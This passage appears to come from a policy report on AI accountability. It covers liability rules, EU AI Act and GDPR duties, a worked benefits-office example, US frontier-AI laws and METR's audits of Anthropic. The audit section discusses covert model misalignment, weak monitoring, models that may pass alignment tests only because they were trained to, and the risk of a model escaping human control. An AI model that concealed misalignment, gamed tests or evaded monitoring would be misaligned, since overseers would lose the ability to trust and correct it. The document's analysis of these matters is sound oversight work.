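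California has gone further by statute. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest appeal to the responsibility gap, but defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else shares the fault. They may therefore use Matthias's point about unpredictable machines to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

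Under the European Union's new product liability rules, an injured person in many cases does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The rules apply to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and they expressly count software, including AI, as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces with an update.

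Proving a defect in an AI system can be very hard for an outsider. Courts can therefore order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. However, manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so some victims of unforeseeable faults will get nothing under these rules.

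The rules would also do little for most of the city's claimants. They cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A family that lost two months of rent support would therefore usually have to rely on benefits law, an appeal or a claim against the city under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

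Because of these limits, a city that wants to treat claimants fairly has to promise more than product liability law requires. It can pay the claimant first, then recover the money from the provider if the provider caused the fault. A supply contract with a low cap on the provider's liability leaves the city with most of the risk, so officials should check that clause before they sign.

### Duties in the benefits office

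The city can now write down who does what. The table assumes two caseworkers who review refusals, a third who reviews none and can therefore audit decisions independently, and an analyst. The EU's AI Act also imposes some of these duties. The head of benefits appears often in the last column because they control the staff and time the others need. A caseworker who has the necessary staff and time but still doesn't read the files is personally responsible for that.

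| Duty | Who does it | What it involves | Who answers to the city if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The analyst, with the caseworkers supplying the right answers | Run 1,500 past claims, plus extra claims from small groups, before launch and before every update | The head of benefits, who compares the results with the city's limits and signs the approval |
| Review | The two caseworkers | Read all 2,000 monthly refusals for six minutes each before the letters go out, using 200 of their 280 hours | The head of benefits for time and authority; each caseworker for careful work |
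| Monitor | The third caseworker audits, and the analyst tracks the results | Decide 400 random claims again each month, taking 133 hours, and investigate at 14 errors | The analyst for reporting an alarm; the head of benefits for acting on it |
| Stop | The duty manager, with a deputy at nights and weekends | Suspend automatic refusals at 17 errors; any caseworker can suspend one kind of decision until the next working day | The duty manager |
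| Fix | A named engineer at the provider | Report known faults and planned changes to the analyst, repair the cause and keep the previous version available | The provider, under the supply contract |
| Hear appeals | An official outside the benefits team | Consider new facts, decide again and tell the analyst about repeated causes | The head of appeals |
| Compensate | The city's finance director | Pay arrears and a fixed sum at once, assess larger losses afterwards and reclaim the provider's share | The city's chief executive |

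## What laws and outside auditors check

A city that takes on these duties voluntarily can drop them when money runs short. Laws make some of them compulsory, and outside auditors can check whether an organisation carries them out. The European Union's rules cover organisations that use AI to make important decisions about people, such as the benefits office. The US state laws on frontier AI cover only the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

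### How the EU's AI Act divides the work

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that other EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices and machinery. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, so the benefits office's system is high-risk.

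| Article | Who must act | Main duty | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Show the income figures behind a refusal and let a caseworker reverse it |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, and make it cope with faults and errors |
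| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Appoint and train the caseworkers |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Gather audit results from every city that uses it |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | Report a fault that has led to serious harm |

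Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against measures and thresholds that the provider itself chooses beforehand. A city that wants the system to wrongly refuse no more than one in 160 eligible claims has to put that limit in its supply contract.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires an outside body to assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. For most uses listed in Annex III, including benefits systems, the provider assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. National authorities can later demand the documents and inspect the product, but a benefits system may be used to refuse claims before any outsider has tested it.

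The Act also requires a public body to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to tell claimants that it uses the system. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which comes close to the claim to reasons.

Under Article 73, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Refusing people because of their nationality could qualify, but refusing them because the system misread their bank statements might not, unless someone became seriously ill after losing their home. The national authority will therefore never hear about many wrongful refusals, so the city has to track them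 itself.

### Article 14 and what overseers need

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

The Act meets two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight fairly well, causal power and epistemic access, but it deals poorly with a third, self-control. A warning about automation bias is a weak remedy, since trained doctors still followed wrong advice. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions how many files a caseworker must read in an hour. An authority could interpret the "support" in Article 26 to include enough time, but a city could also interpret it to mean only a helpdesk.

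The Act does even less to ensure that overseers have fitting intentions. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, so it would probably have ruled out the bans on overrides in some Polish job centres. It would have done less to help counsellors who had the authority but were afraid to use it.

Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. A provider can supply a stop button, an explanation and a warning, and a city can supply a trained caseworker, without either knowing whether the caseworker catches half of the system's mistakes or a tenth. No single minimum detection rate would suit every system, but technical standards could require the provider to publish the rate measured in a realistic test, and the deployer to repeat the test with its own staff.

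When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. The main duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other parts of the Act kept their dates; for example, since August 2026 organisations have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

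The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons: the technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. These delays made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. This is a good argument where Article 15 is concerned, because a provider told to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no standard to follow and no authority to ask, might spend a lot on the wrong tests and have to start again.

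The need to wait for European standards is a much weaker argument for delaying the staffing duty in Article 26 than for delaying the technical duties, because a city can train its caseworkers and give them the authority to overrule a machine without such a standard. Legislators could have kept the staffing duty on its original date and postponed the technical ones.

The preamble also describes the changes as simplifying the Act without reducing its protection. That may be true in the long run, but people affected by these systems before December 2027 will have less protection than they would have had under the original timetable. The benefits system refuses 100 eligible claimants a month, or 1,600 over the 16-month delay. Nobody knows how many of those refusals the Act would have prevented.

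For some systems the delay is much longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a provider launched the benefits system in October 2026, the duties would have applied at once under the original timetable, but under the new one they may not apply for almost four years. A private lender that launched a credit-scoring system in the same month might never have to comply. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid large changes after it.

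The amendments also weaken a duty that applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they need only take measures to support that knowledge, because legislators thought the stricter rule unsuitable for many organisations, especially small ones. Another change should help with oversight by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The benefits office could use such data to check whether its wrongful refusals mostly affect one ethnic group, though the law does not require this.

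### The right to human intervention

EU data-protection law has covered automated decisions since 2018, and the delay does not affect it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies to decisions made by simple rules as well as by AI, so it would have covered a scheme like Robodebt in the EU.

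The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally need a law that authorises its automated decisions, and that law would contain the safeguards.

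Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply if a caseworker takes a real part in each refusal. An organisation can therefore gain from adding a reviewer who does nothing, because the people affected lose the special protections for automated decisions if a court accepts the reviewer as real. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 by adopting guidelines that require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

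Courts have applied a similar test. Uber used software to detect suspected fraud by its drivers and then cut off their accounts. It said that a team of employees had reviewed the cases. A Dutch district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. The conflicting rulings suggest that it is hard to judge a review process from a company's description of it.

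In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. A provider therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the last step to its customer.

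A caseworker who spends six minutes comparing a refusal with the documents, and can reverse it, probably satisfies the guidelines, but one who has 100 seconds probably does not. In court, the number of planted errors that caseworkers caught would be better evidence for the city than the override rate, which would prove little on its own.

### US rules for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train very large models, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protects whistleblowers.

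New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar revenue threshold and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A related Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

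The laws set very different deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days at most; 10 days if someone has died; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
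| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours |

A short reporting deadline helps only after someone has noticed the incident. If the benefits system's error rate doubled, the monthly audits would take about two months on average to detect it, and a 15-day limit would not shorten that. An organisation that never looks for faults may never trigger the deadline, so reporting rules have little effect without monitoring duties, such as those in Articles 26 and 72.

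The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

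Legal duties can also lead developers to promise less. SB 53 obliges a developer to follow its published framework, so every commitment in the framework creates a legal risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin alleging that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its own safety policy and has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but a regulator who checks only the legal document would miss the company's more demanding promises.

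### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The nonprofit METR has published several outside checks on frontier developers. In August 2026 Anthropic released a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

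Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that their known misalignment would cause little harm, and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent less severe misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Because the argument has several layers, it does not necessarily fail if one claim is weak.

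In October, three METR researchers checked this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after the company commented, but did not change its conclusions.

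METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

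A reassuring result from a method that might miss the danger is worth very little. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that the risk is high. If the method would report a low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high, a reassuring report should reduce the belief only to about 14%:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

If the method missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the same report would reduce the belief that the risk is high to about 1.4%. These numbers are invented, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are about whether that miss rate is nearer to 60% or to 5%.

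Safety that comes from limited capabilities also disappears as models improve. In November METR assessed a different danger, that AI could speed up research and development, including AI research, beyond what people can manage. This time it had far more access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that July's models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

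The deeper access made the findings harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers of the October review could compare its reasoning with the public version of Anthropic's report, but in November they had to trust METR's judgement on much more.

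Even a review of documents can find mistakes. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its review of an earlier Anthropic report, which relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and METR thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

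### How independent are the auditors?

An auditor that depends on the company it audits for money, information or permission to publish may be too lenient. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

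Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators now work in Anthropic's offices with access much like an employee's, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

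Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's oversight of Anthropic is not enough, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

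Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can publish a warning but cannot stop a release. Whether METR is independent is harder to settle. It has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike, which suggests that it is, but none of them obliged the company to withdraw a model, and a finding that did would be a harder test. Giving a regulator the power to appoint the auditors and guarantee their access would answer much of the criticism, whoever the auditors were.

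Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even independent auditors would face a more basic problem. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

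For now, an auditor of a frontier developer can determine whether the company followed its own procedures and whether its argument contains errors. They can also give an informed opinion about the risk, but they have no equivalent of a measured error rate.

### Auditing an ordinary deployer

The benefits office would be much easier to audit, because its decisions usually have right answers. An outside auditor could pick 300 refusals at random and have experienced caseworkers from another city decide them again. At 20 minutes each and €30 an hour, this would cost about €3,000. If 15 of the refusals were wrong, the auditor would estimate an error rate of 5%, with a range of about 3% to 8%. The auditor could also plant errors to test whether the office's own caseworkers catch them.

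Yet the AI Act does not require the office to have such an audit. Illinois and the Accord provide for outside auditors at companies whose most serious risks nobody knows how to measure, while many other organisations check themselves, even though an auditor could count their errors. The difference is partly justified, because a frontier model could harm far more people than one city's software. But frontier rules would not help a claimant who had lost rent support, even if the city's system ran on a frontier model, because a wrongful refusal is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

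An audit of the office's documents would be even cheaper, but it could miss the most important problems. The city could produce a signed risk assessment, training certificates and a list of named overseers, all genuine, while its caseworkers had 100 seconds for each file. To find out whether oversight works, auditors have to look at decisions and the time staff spent on them. The threat of a fine may not make the city more careful, because each EU country decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined under the Act.

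Real testing is expensive for small deployers because a test needs about as many cases in a small town as in a large city. If two caseworkers each spend 20 minutes on each of 1,500 test claims, the work takes 1,000 hours and costs €30,000. That is €0.25 a claim for a city with 120,000 claims a year and €12.50 a claim for a town with 2,400. The 2026 amendments extend some of the Act's relief for small businesses to companies with up to 749 employees. This includes simpler documents and lower limits on fines, but neither reduces the number of claims a test needs.

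Fifty such towns using the same software could share one €30,000 test, at €600 each. Each town would still need a small local check, because the same software can perform very differently in different places, as one sepsis model did across hospitals. A town that rereads 150 local claims and finds no serious errors can conclude only that the serious error rate is probably below 2%. That check would cost about €1,500 in staff time and would still reveal a gross fault, such as a system that cannot read the local employer's payslips.
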